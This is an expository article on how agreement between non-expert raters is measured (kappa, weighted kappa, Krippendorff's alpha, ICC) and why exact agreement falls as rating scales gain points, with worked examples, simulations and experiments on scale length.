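# How reliably non-experts rate behaviour on graded scales, and how disagreement grows with the number of scale points

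## Graded ratings and how agreement between raters is measured

People with no special training often grade the behaviour of robots, chatbots or other people on a numbered scale. Suppose two people who have never worked with robots each watch the same ten short clips of a robot tidying a kitchen and mark every clip good or bad. They then rate each clip again with a whole number from 0 to 10, a task similar to one researchers have given crowd workers. Their answers will probably match on most clips the first time and on far fewer the second. The eleven-point ratings may be worse, but the drop in matches doesn't establish that, because agreement can be measured in several ways, and some measures can rise while others fall.

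A non-expert here is someone without training in the task or subject they are judging, so a surgeon can be an expert on sutures and a non-expert on robot arms. A graded scale is an ordered set of answers, and the number of scale points, k, is the number of different answers it allows. A good-or-bad scale has k = 2, and a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10 has k = 11. Because the answers are ordered, two raters who give 7 and 8 disagree less than two who give 2 and 8. Disagreements between unordered labels, such as "kitchen" and "garage", can't be compared by size in this way.

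AI developers often use ratings like these as a training signal. They collect scores for many outputs, or choices between pairs of outputs, and fit a separate model, called the reward model, to predict how people would judge outputs that nobody has rated. They then train the AI system itself, usually by reinforcement learning, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The raters take no part in this second stage, so one rater's harshness, or a general habit of avoiding the ends of the scale, can affect the system only through the reward model. Random scatter in the ratings makes that model harder to fit.

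### Matches, near misses and chance

Exact agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same rating. Agreement within ±t is the share on which their ratings differ by at most t points. This looser measure is useful when raters make similar judgments but choose different numbers. In *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, Tinsley and Weiss (1975) give the example of three raters who score a counsellor's empathy 7, 8 and 9 out of 9. No two ratings match, yet all three raters think the counsellor very empathetic. Because a researcher can widen t until the result looks respectable, Tinsley and Weiss want researchers to fix t before collecting any data and to report exact agreement as well.

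Neither measure accounts for agreement by chance. In an example from *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), two observers, Meg and Owen, sort ten items into 0s and 1s and agree on six. Meg answers 0 eight times and Owen six times, so if both had assigned those same answers at random, they would have agreed on average on 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of items. Their actual agreement of 60% is only four percentage points higher.

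Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, puts that on a standard footing. As James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets it out:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed exact agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater gives each score. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance and negative for agreement worse than chance. For Meg and Owen, kappa is (0.60 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.09.

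Plain kappa ignores the order of the scale, so a 7 against an 8 costs as much as a 0 against a 10. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, added weights for the size of a disagreement. In the notation of Warrens (2012), in *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa*:

κw = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ pᵢ qⱼ)

The sums run over every pair of scale points i and j. The term aᵢⱼ is the share of items that the first rater put at i and the second put at j, pᵢ is the share of all items that the first rater put at i, and qⱼ is the share that the second put at j. Quadratically weighted kappa uses wᵢⱼ = (i − j)², so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. With linear weights, wᵢⱼ = |i − j|, it counts twice as much.

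All these kappas need the same two people to rate every item. Crowd work rarely looks like that: dozens of people each rate a handful of clips, and some clips get five ratings while others get three. Krippendorff's alpha copes with any number of raters and with gaps in the data:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and Dₑ the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. The user has to choose what counts as disagreement, and the choice shows in the result. On one set of ratings by four observers, Krippendorff gets 0.74 treating the numbers as mere labels, 0.82 treating them as ranks and 0.85 using squared differences. (James states that for two raters and unordered labels alpha is equivalent to Cohen's kappa. It isn't quite. Meg and Owen's alpha is 0.095 and their kappa 0.091, because alpha pools the two raters' answers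 and adjusts for the small sample.)

### The same number, or the same order

Agreement means that raters give each item the same number. Reliability means that they put the items in the same order with the same spacing, even if one rater always scores two points higher than the other. More exactly, reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items.

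The usual estimate of agreement between raters is the intraclass correlation (ICC). *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen, 2019) models each rating as the sum of four parts: an overall mean, the item's departure from that mean, the rater's severity (a steady tendency to score low or high) and noise. The variances of the item, rater and noise parts are σ²ᵢ, σ²ᵣ and σ²ₙ. These variances define two versions of the ICC.

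Absolute agreement: ICC(A,1) = σ²ᵢ / (σ²ᵢ + σ²ᵣ + σ²ₙ)

Consistency: ICC(C,1) = σ²ᵢ / (σ²ᵢ + σ²ₙ)

The "1" means that the figure describes a single rater. The two formulas differ only in whether severity counts as error. Nobody observes these variances directly, so researchers estimate them from a table of n items by m raters, using mean squares (the standard measures of spread in an analysis of variance):

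ICC(A,1) = (MSᵢ − MSₑ) / (MSᵢ + (m − 1)MSₑ + (m/n)(MSᵣ − MSₑ))

where the subscripts stand for items, raters and leftover error.

Tinsley and Weiss illustrate the difference between agreement and consistency with invented ratings of ten counsellors by three judges on a nine-point scale. In one case, the second judge always scores two points above the first, and the third two points above the second. Exact agreement is zero, but the consistency ICC is 1.00. When Tinsley and Weiss count differences in severity between judges as error, the ICC falls to 0.18. That figure comes from an older formula with no separate term for severity. Liljequist and colleagues show that this formula estimates neither the consistency ICC nor the absolute-agreement ICC properly when raters differ in severity. The absolute-agreement formula gives 0.36 on the same ratings.

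In another of their cases, three judges agree closely but the ICC is slightly below zero. The judges give almost nothing but 3s, 4s and 5s. They are within one point of each other on seven of the ten counsellors and within two points on all ten. Either the counsellors barely differ or the judges have not used enough of the scale, so the ratings vary little from one counsellor to another. An ICC therefore depends on the items as well as the raters. The same two people would look more reliable rating clips that ranged from very poor to excellent than rating ten competent ones.

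Whether severity should count as error depends on how the ratings are collected and used. If the same people rate every clip and only the ranking matters, a harsh rater doesn't affect the result. But in most crowd work different people rate different clips, so a clip can score badly because its rater was harsh, and the absolute-agreement version is the appropriate one.

### Ten clips on five points

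Here are invented ratings of ten clips by two people, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good).

| Clip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Rater B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The raters match on clips 2, 4, 8 and 9, so exact agreement is 40%. They differ by one point on the other six, so agreement within ±1 is 100%. The second figure slightly overstates how well they agree, because if each rater had assigned the same ratings to the clips at random, 54% of clips would still be expected to fall within a point.

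Rater A used every scale point twice, so chance agreement is 20% regardless of B's ratings. Plain kappa is therefore (0.40 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.25. For quadratically weighted kappa, the observed disagreement is the average squared gap between the two ratings of each clip. The raters differed by one point on six of the ten clips, so this is 0.6. The expected disagreement is the average squared gap across all pairings of A's ratings with B's, which is 3.8. Weighted kappa is therefore κw = 1 − 0.6/3.8 = 0.84. Alpha with squared differences is 0.85 and the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.86. These values are close to κw, as expected, because all three measures square the gaps.

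The same twenty ratings give 40%, 100%, 0.25 or 0.84, depending on how agreement is measured. The 40% is the relevant figure for deciding whether clip 6 deserves a 2 or a 3, but the 0.84 is reassuring for anyone who wants to sort the better clips from the worse ones.

If we collapse the scale to two points, counting 3 and above as good, the raters agree on eight of the ten clips. Each rater calls six clips good, so chance agreement is 52% and kappa is 0.58. (With two scale points, all disagreements are the same size, so weighted and unweighted kappa are equal.) Going from two points to five therefore halves exact agreement, from 80% to 40%, but raises quadratically weighted kappa from 0.58 to 0.84. These numbers are invented, so they are not evidence about real raters, and ten clips would be far too few to estimate anything, but they show that exact agreement can fall while weighted kappa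 rises.

Warrens cites 1996 work by Brenner and Kliebsch showing that quadratically weighted kappa tends to increase with the number of categories. A higher value on a finer scale is therefore weak evidence on its own that people rated better.

Warrens criticises quadratically weighted kappa because it can stay the same when exact agreement rises. For example, if two raters have exact agreement of 45% and a quadratic kappa of 0.50 on 29 items rated on a three-point scale, adding 71 items that both place in the middle category raises exact agreement to 84% but leaves the quadratic kappa at 0.50. Warrens proves that this happens on any scale with an odd number of points if one rater uses the points symmetrically (the two end points equally often, the next two in equally often, and so on). Linearly weighted kappa rises from 0.34 to 0.54 in the same example, and Warrens recommends it to anyone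 who wants a single index of agreement. The criticism seems right for a measure of agreement, but quadratic kappa is easier to defend as a measure of reliability. The 71 extra items dilute the disagreements and the spread between items in the same proportion, so the raters are no better at telling items apart than before.

The same confusion affects the verbal labels for these statistics. Under a widely used convention that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, a kappa above 0.21 is "fair" and one above 0.81 is "almost perfect". By that standard, the agreement between raters A and B is fair under plain kappa and almost perfect under quadratic kappa. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) calls it a category error to apply the convention to AI judges, and proposes minimum alphas that depend on the stakes: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 where the scores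 decide whether a system goes into use. Those cut-offs are also judgements, but they take into account what the ratings are for.

Studies often report no figure for agreement between raters. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic. Caban chose the papers to cover known ways of going wrong, so this proportion is not an estimate for the field. Still, Tinsley and Weiss complained as early as 1975 that almost no published counselling research using rating scales reported agreement between raters.

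### One rater twice, many raters once

Self-agreement is how often one rater gives the same item the same rating on a second occasion. Tinsley and Weiss warn against using it as a substitute for agreement between raters. Three judges who disagree about everything could each repeat their own ratings perfectly. If the second session comes soon after the first, people remember their earlier ratings, which inflates self-agreement. If the behaviour has changed in between, an accurate rater will look inconsistent. Recorded clips keep the behaviour the same, but people can still remember how they rated it.

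Self-agreement is still useful because it helps separate the two parts of the noise term. In the fuller version of the model that Liljequist and colleagues discuss, noise consists of an interaction, which is a particular rater's reaction to a particular item, and a residual error. A rater who favours clip 6 will probably still favour it next week, but a slip of attention will not recur. If two people each repeat their own ratings closely but rank the clips differently, they have different standards, and taking more care will not make them agree. If neither can reproduce their own ratings, much of their disagreement is error.

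Averaging over several raters shrinks both kinds of noise. If raters err independently, the mean of m ratings has the same item variance as a single rating but only 1/m of the unwanted variance. Put that into the ICC and the Spearman-Brown formula drops out:

R = mr / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where r is the reliability of one rater and R that of the average of m raters. Take r = 0.40, which is poor: more than half of the variation in one person's ratings is unwanted. Five such raters give R = (5 × 0.40) / (1 + 4 × 0.40) = 2.0 / 2.6 = 0.77. Ten give 0.87. Most of the gain comes from the first few people.

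A reliability figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it describes a single rater or a panel. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students rate the same items and computed both figures. With twelve raters, a single-rater reliability of 0.40 corresponds to a panel reliability of 0.89, so a panel can be excellent even when its individual raters are mediocre. The formula also assumes that raters' errors are independent. If every rater mistakes a slow robot for a careful one, averaging preserves the mistake, and the formula counts it as reliability.

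## Why finer scales produce more disagreement

Two people can form nearly the same impression of a clip and still give it different numbers, because each has to round that impression to a point on the scale. In the usual model, a rater's impression equals the clip's true standing (its latent score) plus some noise, and the rater reports the scale point whose range contains that impression. The borders between neighbouring ranges are called cut points, and a scale with k points has k − 1 of them.

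Let the latent score run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and divide that range into k equal intervals, one for each scale point. Suppose one rater's impression of a clip is 0.62 and another's is 0.77, so their impressions are 0.15 apart whichever scale they use. On a good-or-bad scale, both choose good. On a five-point scale, both choose the fourth point. On a seven-point scale, one chooses the fifth point and the other the sixth. On a scale from 0 to 10, they choose 6 and 8, and on a scale from 0 to 100, they choose 62 and 77.

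### Counting the cut points between two impressions

The gap between two ratings, in points, is the number of cut points that lie between the two impressions. This makes the average gap easy to work out. Call the difference between the impressions d, as a share of the range. If the clips are evenly spread, the stretch between the two impressions could lie anywhere on the range, so it covers any particular cut point with probability of about |d|. Adding up those probabilities over all k − 1 cut points, and averaging over clips, gives

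mean gap ≈ (k − 1) × E|d|

where E|d| is the average distance between two raters' impressions. The formula ignores what happens at the ends of the scale, where a rater with an extreme impression has no further point to choose.

The table applies it to raters whose impressions differ by 0.15 of the range on average.

| Scale points (k) | Mean gap in points | Mean gap as share of range | Exact agreement | Single-rater reliability |
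|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 85% | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 50% | 0.81 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 38% | 0.83 |
| 11 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 26% | 0.83 |
| 101 | 15 | 0.15 | 6% | 0.84 |

Beyond the formula, the last two columns assume that each rater's noise is normally distributed, which makes its standard deviation 0.133 of the range, and that raters whose impression falls beyond an end of the scale pick the end point. Reliability is the absolute-agreement ICC, which equals quadratically weighted kappa in this set-up. The end-point assumption also reduces the mean gaps slightly, and the largest falls from 15 points to about 13.5.

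The same two people, with the same opinions, go from matching on 85% of clips on the coarser scale to matching on 6% on the finer one. Even the 6% overstates their agreement, since about two thirds of those matches come from clips so good or so bad that both raters hit the end of the scale. Yet the gap between their ratings hasn't changed as a share of the range, and their ratings have become more reliable. Exact agreement also fell on the finer scale when crowd workers judged a robot on two scales.

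Counting near misses as agreement makes scales of different lengths comparable only if the allowed gap grows with the scale. One point is a quarter of the range on a five-point scale but a tenth of it on an eleven-point scale. Agreement within ±1 will therefore fall as the scale gets longer, just as exact agreement does, even if raters are no less consistent.

### What rounding costs

Reliability rises in the table because a coarse scale discards information. A rater who can only answer "good" or "bad" gives the same rating to a clip at 0.55 and a clip at 0.95.

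The size of the loss is easy to calculate for a single rating. Treat each rating as standing for the middle of its interval. The interval is 1/k wide, so rounding moves an impression by at most 1/(2k), and if impressions fall evenly within the interval the mean squared error is

rounding variance = 1/(12k²)

as a share of the squared range. Evenly spread impressions have a variance of 1/12, so rounding loses 1/k² of it: a quarter at two points, 4% at five and 2% at seven.

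How much rounding matters depends on how noisy the rater is. In the table, each rater's noise has a variance of 0.0177. Rounding to two points adds error with a variance of 0.0208, which is more than the rater's noise. At five points the rounding error is 0.0033, less than a fifth of the noise, and at seven it is 0.0017, about a tenth. Going from seven points to 101 can remove only that 0.0017, which is why reliability hardly changes after the third row.

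A more accurate rater would benefit from more than seven points. If the two impressions differed by 0.05 on average instead of 0.15, the rounding error at seven points would be nearly as large as the noise, and a very fine scale would nearly halve the total error. The figure of seven therefore applies only to rather noisy raters, though it is probably a fair guess for non-experts.

The loss from using a coarse scale is larger under other assumptions. *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales* (Sun, Schmidt and Henry, 2025) quotes a 1982 calculation by Olsson, Drasgow and Dorans of how much coarse ratings shrink a correlation when raters make no errors. The observed correlation is about 0.945 times the true one with seven categories, and 0.999 times with 100. The loss of around 5% at seven points is still small compared with the noise in most people's ratings.

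Although noise usually makes ratings less accurate, it can improve their average when the scale is coarse. Medo and Wakeling (2010), in *The effect of discrete vs. continuous-valued ratings on reputation and ranking systems*, simulated 1,000 users who each rated about a tenth of 1,000 objects. When they restricted the ratings to whole numbers from 1 to 5, estimates of the objects' quality were least accurate for users who made no errors. If an object's true quality is 3.4, raters who make no errors all give it a 3, so the average is also 3. Raters whose impressions stray by up to half a point in either direction give it a 3 about 60% of the time and a 4 the other 40%, which averages to 3.4. Engineers use the same technique, called dither, when they add noise to a signal before digitising it. Noise doesn't improve a single rating, and a finer scale removes most of the need for it.

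### What the simple model leaves out

The model so far makes several assumptions that are not quite true of real raters. It assumes that they all have the same evenly spaced cut points, use the whole scale, pay attention, and perceive a clip equally well whatever scale they are about to use.

Raters can disagree because they use different cut points. If one person calls a clip good from 0.4 upwards and another only from 0.6, they will disagree about every clip in between, even if neither makes any perceptual error. On a longer scale, a constant difference in severity behaves like d. A difference of 0.1 of the range amounts to a tenth of a point on a two-point scale and a whole point on a scale from 0 to 10.

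Disagreement can be useful, though, when it comes from raters' different cut points between good and bad. Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, study raters who perceive perfectly and agree on the order of all the items, but who each have their own unknown cut point. If every cut point were 0.5, the raters would agree on every clip, but their ratings could not show whether a clip of quality 0.9 was better than one of quality 0.6. A harsher rater, with a cut point between the two, would rate only the better clip as good.

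Villemaud and colleagues prove that the number of raters needed to rank n items almost perfectly this way grows as n². Ranking 100 clips would take about 10,000 people. On a scale with k points, each person provides k − 1 cut points instead of one, so the number of people needed falls by a factor of k − 1. With eleven points, about 1,000 people would be enough. The cut points also have to fall in the part of the range where the clips are. If every clip is in the top half but the cut points are spread over the whole range, the remaining error in the ranking doubles. These results assume idealised raters who never make mistakes, so they aren't a guide to how many people to hire, but they show why low exact agreement is a poor reason to reject a set of ratings.

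Cut points can also shift within one person, so a rater may require more for a 7 on Tuesday than on Monday. Standard signal detection theory, the branch of psychology behind much of this modelling, assumes that cut points don't vary. An older extension called the Law of Categorical Judgment lets them vary, but Rosner and Kochanski (2009), in *The Law of Categorical Judgment (Corrected)*, showed that its long-accepted equation could produce negative probabilities, and derived a replacement. In the ratings, a shifting cut point looks just like extra noise in the rater's impression, and a longer scale has more cut points for the rater to hold steady.

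Raters may also skip some of the points on a scale. Many people who answer on a scale from 0 to 100 use only multiples of ten, which turns it into an eleven-point scale. In the model, this would raise their exact agreement from 6% to about 26% even though they see the clips no better. High exact agreement on a very long scale is therefore a reason to check which numbers people used.

In *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales*, Kutscher and Eid (2024) looked for superfluous scale points among 7,042 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers rated their own wellbeing on four, six or eleven points. When people use a scale as intended, each point is the most likely answer at some level of underlying wellbeing. If a point is never the most likely answer, the estimated cut points between answers come out in the wrong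 order. Between 55% and 58% of the workers used the scale as intended when they had chosen its length, an increase of 12–15% over randomly assigned scales. Kutscher and Eid also cite earlier work in which shorter scales kept the points in order better than longer ones did. The workers were rating themselves rather than someone else's behaviour, so the percentages may not carry over, but people who have trouble using an assigned scale to rate their own lives would probably also have trouble using one to rate robots.

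Some disagreement also comes from guessing. Two unrelated ratings match half the time on a two-point scale, 9% of the time on an eleven-point scale and 1% on a 101-point scale, so a guess is much easier to spot on a long scale. A guess also raises the mean gap more than an imprecise rating does. On an eleven-point scale, two unrelated ratings differ by 3.6 points on average. If raters guess a tenth of the time, 19% of pairs contain at least one guess, and the mean gap in the table rises from 1.5 points to about 1.9.

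The most important omission is that the scale itself may affect how noisy people's ratings are. Leonard Simms, a psychologist interviewed for the University at Buffalo's *Strongly agree* (2019), argues that people can't make the fine distinctions that a slider or a nine-point scale requires, so the additional precision is only apparent. If people just failed to benefit from the additional points, reliability would level off, as in the table. It would fall only if the longer scale made their ratings worse, perhaps because choosing between so many answers is tiring or confusing.

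In a laboratory experiment reported in *A signal detection theory analysis of a category judgment experiment*, listeners rated the loudness of tones and told them apart less well when they had more categories to choose from. The proposed explanation is that the cut points between categories shifted more when there were more of them. The evidence on memory is mixed. According to *The range of confidence scales does not affect the relationship*, Benjamin, Tullis and Lee found that people recognised words less well when they answered on four or eight points than when they said yes or no, while other experiments suggest that the length of the scale may not matter. Rating loudness and recognising words are both very different from judging whether a robot behaved well, and it isn't obvious whether the effect of adding scale points would be larger or smaller for that task.

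### Simulations with a fixed amount of noise, and with more

Sun and colleagues simulated both possibilities. They drew true scores from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, then added noise with a standard deviation between 0.1 and 1.0 to get each impression. They divided the range from −2 to 2 into equal intervals, varying the number from 2 to 100. Their main measure of success was the rank correlation between the true and reported scores, which is similar to reliability but does not measure agreement between raters.

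With noise held constant, the correlation rose quickly up to about four to six scale points, flattened somewhere between five and ten, and stayed flat up to 100. The table above shows the same pattern, as expected, because the two models are nearly the same.

When they then let the noise grow with the number of points, on scales from 2 to 20, the plateau became a peak. The best number of points was seven when noise grew slowly, five when it grew at a medium rate, and four when it grew fast.

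| Growth of noise | Noise at 2 points | Noise at 20 points | Best number of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.05 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Medium | 0.1 | 1.0 | 5 |
| Fast | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |

In all three cases, a person's ratings are ten times as noisy on a twenty-point scale as on a two-point scale. Sun and colleagues chose this tenfold increase without measuring it in anyone, and they say that the best numbers of scale points depend on it. If noise grew more slowly with the number of points, the peak would come later and be harder to distinguish from a plateau.

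If noise keeps rising with the number of scale points, k, there is probably a best number of points. Once rounding error is small, adding points gains almost nothing, so even a modest increase in noise is enough to make a longer scale worse. There could be exceptions, because rounding error shrinks in proportion to 1/k². If the noise levelled off faster than that, more points would always help a little.

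Sun and colleagues go further and say they believe noise cannot be independent of the number of response options. Their simulation can't support this claim, because the claim is one of the two assumptions they put into it. Settling the question requires giving people different scales.

### The simulation behind the seven-point rule

In *The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories*, Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer (1985) simulated agreement between raters on scales of 2 to 100 points. They wanted to advise clinical researchers who had no prior reason to prefer a particular number of categories.

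Each simulated pair of raters rated 200 cases. To resemble clinical practice, the rate of identical ratings was set at an average of 30%, 50%, 60% or 70%. When the two raters disagreed, each gave the higher rating half of the time in some conditions, while in others the split was 60/40, 70/30 or 90/10. There were 240 conditions plus one additional one, each run 10,000 times. Reliability was measured with an ICC equivalent to quadratically weighted kappa.

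Cicchetti and colleagues found that reliability was always lowest with two scale points and highest with 100. With two points, reliability was not statistically significant in some conditions. The largest jump came between two points and three, and the gains after seven were tiny. When the raters matched on 60% of cases and their disagreements did not lean in either direction, reliability was 0.54 at seven points and 0.59 at 100, both "fair" by the rough labels the study used. Cicchetti and colleagues concluded that seven ordered categories are practically interchangeable with as many as 100.

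In this simulation, exact agreement stays the same however long the scale is, so two raters who match on 60% of cases with seven points also match on 60% with 100. In the cut-point model, the raters would have to improve enormously for that to happen. To match on 60% of clips, their impressions have to be within about 0.06 of each other on average with seven points, and within about 0.004 with 100, which is about fourteen times closer. Raters who agreed that closely on the 100-point scale would have a reliability of nearly 1.00, not 0.59.

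How, then, did the simulation arrive at 0.59? The published numbers suggest an answer. Suppose two raters match on a share p of cases and that the remaining cases are scattered evenly over all the possible pairs of different ratings, so that a 3 against a 4 is as common as a 3 against a 97. If they also use every scale point equally often, then

κ = 1 − (1 − p) × k/(k − 1)

The formula holds for plain kappa and for every weighted version, because the weights cancel out when disagreements are scattered like this. For p = 0.60, it gives 0.20 at two points, 0.40 at three, 0.53 at seven and 0.60 at 100. The last two are within 0.01 of the published values, and the increase from two to three points fits the large jump that Cicchetti and colleagues describe. For p = 0.50, the formula gives exactly zero at two points, which fits their non-significant results.

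If the simulated ratings behaved that way, two raters using the 100-point scale gave exactly the same number 60% of the time and differed by an average of 34 points the rest of the time. Real raters, in contrast, mostly disagree by small amounts, and on a long scale they differ slightly on nearly every item.

It would also mean that the famous curve is mainly a correction for chance. Two raters who use all k points of a scale equally often match by luck 1/k of the time: 50% with two points, 14% with seven and 1% with 100. If observed agreement stays at 60% while chance agreement falls, any chance-corrected measure has to rise, steeply at first and then hardly at all. Because this rise doesn't depend on human perception, the simulation gives no direct evidence about whether people remain reliable as a scale gets longer. Its many runs only make the average under the same assumptions more precise.

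The practical conclusion may still be right. The cut-point model, which allows exact agreement to fall as scale points are added, also produces most of its gains before seven points. But those gains come from a different source, smaller rounding error, and the point at which they level off depends on how noisy the raters are.

### Other simulations, mostly of questionnaires

In earlier simulations, Lissitz and Green (1975) and Jenkins and Taber (1977) found a slightly lower plateau, with reliability rising up to five categories and little after that. Cicchetti and colleagues objected that both studies used only 100 runs per condition, which might be too few. Preston and Colman (2000) review this dispute, along with several experiments in which reliability hardly depended on the number of categories.

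The main difference is probably what reliability means, rather than the number of runs. Much of this literature concerns questionnaires, in which each person answers many related questions and the researcher adds up the answers. Reliability then means that the answers correlate with one another, which does not show whether two people would rate the same clip alike.

Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity*, simulated answers to 30 items from samples of 50 to 500 people, with two to nine response options and correlations between items of 0.2 to 0.9. Reliability and validity both improved with more options. They put the best number at between four and seven, because there was little gain beyond that.

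However, a total over 30 items can be reliable even when the items correlate weakly. The Spearman-Brown formula applies to items as well as raters, and for 30 items it gives a reliability of 0.88 if they correlate at 0.2 and 0.97 if they correlate at 0.5. A finer scale can hardly improve on that, so part of the plateau is a ceiling effect. When someone gives a clip a single rating, there are no other answers to compensate for the rounding. The simulations of single items by Sun and colleagues are more relevant to that case, and their results still level off between five and ten points if noise is constant.

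Bandalos and Enders (1996), in *The Effects of Nonnormality and Number of Response Categories on Reliability*, found that reliability also depends on where the cut points go. They shaped the distribution of ratings to resemble the distribution of the underlying trait, and reliability was higher the closer the resemblance. Adding scale points again stopped improving reliability at five or seven. If nearly every clip earns a 9 or a 10, most of the scale goes unused, which is the same problem that Villemaud and colleagues found with badly placed cut points.

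### How much weighted kappa should rise by itself

All of this gives a way to read the rise in quadratically weighted kappa that tends to come with a longer scale. (The linearly weighted version seems less sensitive to the number of categories, according to Brenner and Kliebsch (1996), in *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories*.)

In the cut-point model, quadratic kappa rises from 0.70 at two points to 0.81 at five, even though the raters' impressions do not change. The rise is partly an artefact, because the raters are no better at judging clips. But a finer scale also loses less information to rounding, so their ratings are more informative to anyone who uses them.

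The expected rise in kappa also works as a baseline for comparing scales of different lengths. Suppose that raters have a quadratic kappa of 0.70 on both a good-or-bad scale and a scale from 0 to 10. If their impressions had been equally good both times, the model predicts that kappa would have been 0.83 on the longer scale. For it to stay at 0.70, the variance of their noise must have roughly doubled, so the equal kappas are not evidence that the length of the scale makes no difference.

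## Experiments that change the number of scale points

Several groups have tested whether longer scales make people less consistent by asking them to rate the same things on scales of different lengths. Most also changed something else about the task, such as the scale's labels or how people entered their answers.

### Shops and restaurants on eleven scales

Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Leicester, to think of a shop or restaurant they had visited and rate five aspects of its service, such as promptness and individual attention. Each person rated all five aspects on eleven scales, one of each length from 2 to 11 points and one with 101 points. The shorter scales were rows of numbers to circle, with "very poor" at one end, "very good" at the other and no labels in between.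 For the 101-point scale, people wrote down a number from 0 to 100. Each person received the scales in a random order. One to three weeks later, 129 of the 149 filled in the same questionnaire again.

| Scale points | Test-retest reliability | Discriminating power (t) | Ease of use | Expresses feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 19.2 | 79 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 16.8 | 81 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 18.6 | 82 | 52 |
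| 5 | 0.91 | 20.8 | 84 | 64 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 21.5 | 81 | 63 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 20.8 | 82 | 69 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 22.2 | 82 | 69 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 23.7 | 81 | 73 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 22.3 | 83 | 76 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 23.0 | 77 | 73 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 23.4 | 74 | 79 |

Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the ratings from the two occasions. Discriminating power is a t statistic for how clearly the ratings separate the third of respondents with the highest overall opinion of the service from the third with the lowest. The last two columns are the respondents' own marks for each scale, out of 100.

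Test-retest reliability was lowest with two to four points and highest with eight and nine. It fell to 0.93 at ten points, 0.92 at eleven and 0.90 at 101. Of these declines, only the drop from eight and nine points to 101 was statistically significant. Preston and Colman compared all 55 pairs of scales, so a couple of borderline results could be due to chance. The 101-point scale was also the only one on which people wrote a number instead of circling one, which may have made their answers less repeatable.

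Even at face value, the decline is far gentler than Sun and colleagues assumed in their simulations. With a correlation of 0.94, the variance of the noise is about 6% of the variance of the real differences (0.06/0.94), and with a correlation of 0.90 it is about 11%. The standard deviation of the noise therefore grew by roughly a third between nine points and 101, whereas Sun and colleagues assumed that it grew tenfold between two points and 20.

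Discriminating power was about the same with 101 points as with nine, and lowest with three. It may differ from test-retest reliability partly because people gave their overall verdict on the service in the same sitting as the detailed ratings. A bad mood that day would lower both, which would show up in the t statistic as a real difference. The overall verdict was also a number from 0 to 100, which may have favoured the 101-point scale because it was the most similar.

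The respondents found the two-point scale quick to use but a very poor way to express their feelings. They gave the 101-point scale the highest mark for expressing feelings and the lowest marks for ease and speed. On the three questions combined, they rated the ten-point scale highest, closely followed by the seven-point and nine-point scales.

None of these figures measures agreement between raters, because everyone rated a shop or restaurant of their own choosing. Preston and Colman cite a 1954 experiment in which Bendig found that reliability between raters was about the same with 3, 5, 7 and 9 points, but lower with 11. They also cite Matell and Jacoby, who tried scales of 2 to 19 points in 1971, found that the number of points had no effect on reliability or validity, and concluded that 2 points may be enough in practice.

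Using all eleven scales in one sitting may also have made the scales look more alike than they are. Someone who has just given a restaurant 8 out of 10 for promptness can easily turn that into 80 out of 100.

### Crowd workers judging politicians' claims

Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020), in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, avoided this problem by giving each worker only one scale. About 600 American workers on Mechanical Turk judged the truthfulness of 180 statements, 120 by American politicians and 60 by Australian politicians. Professional fact-checkers had already rated all the statements, and the workers looked for evidence with a search engine that left out the fact-checkers' verdicts. Some workers used a three-level scale (negative, in-between and positive), some a six-level scale (from "lie" to "true") and some a slider from 0 to 100. Ten workers judged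 each statement on each scale.

The workers hardly agreed with one another on any scale, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.066 and 0.131 for every combination of scale and statement set. These results don't rule out an effect of the number of levels. When agreement is this low, the cut-point model predicts that going from three levels to 101 would raise alpha by only two or three hundredths, which an experiment of this size could easily fail to detect.

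Workers' agreement with the fact-checkers was also similar on all three scales, except for the slider with the Australian statements. Roitero and colleagues measured agreement by checking whether a worker put pairs of statements in the same order as the fact-checkers, leaving out ties. They attributed the exception to the way this measure handles ties.

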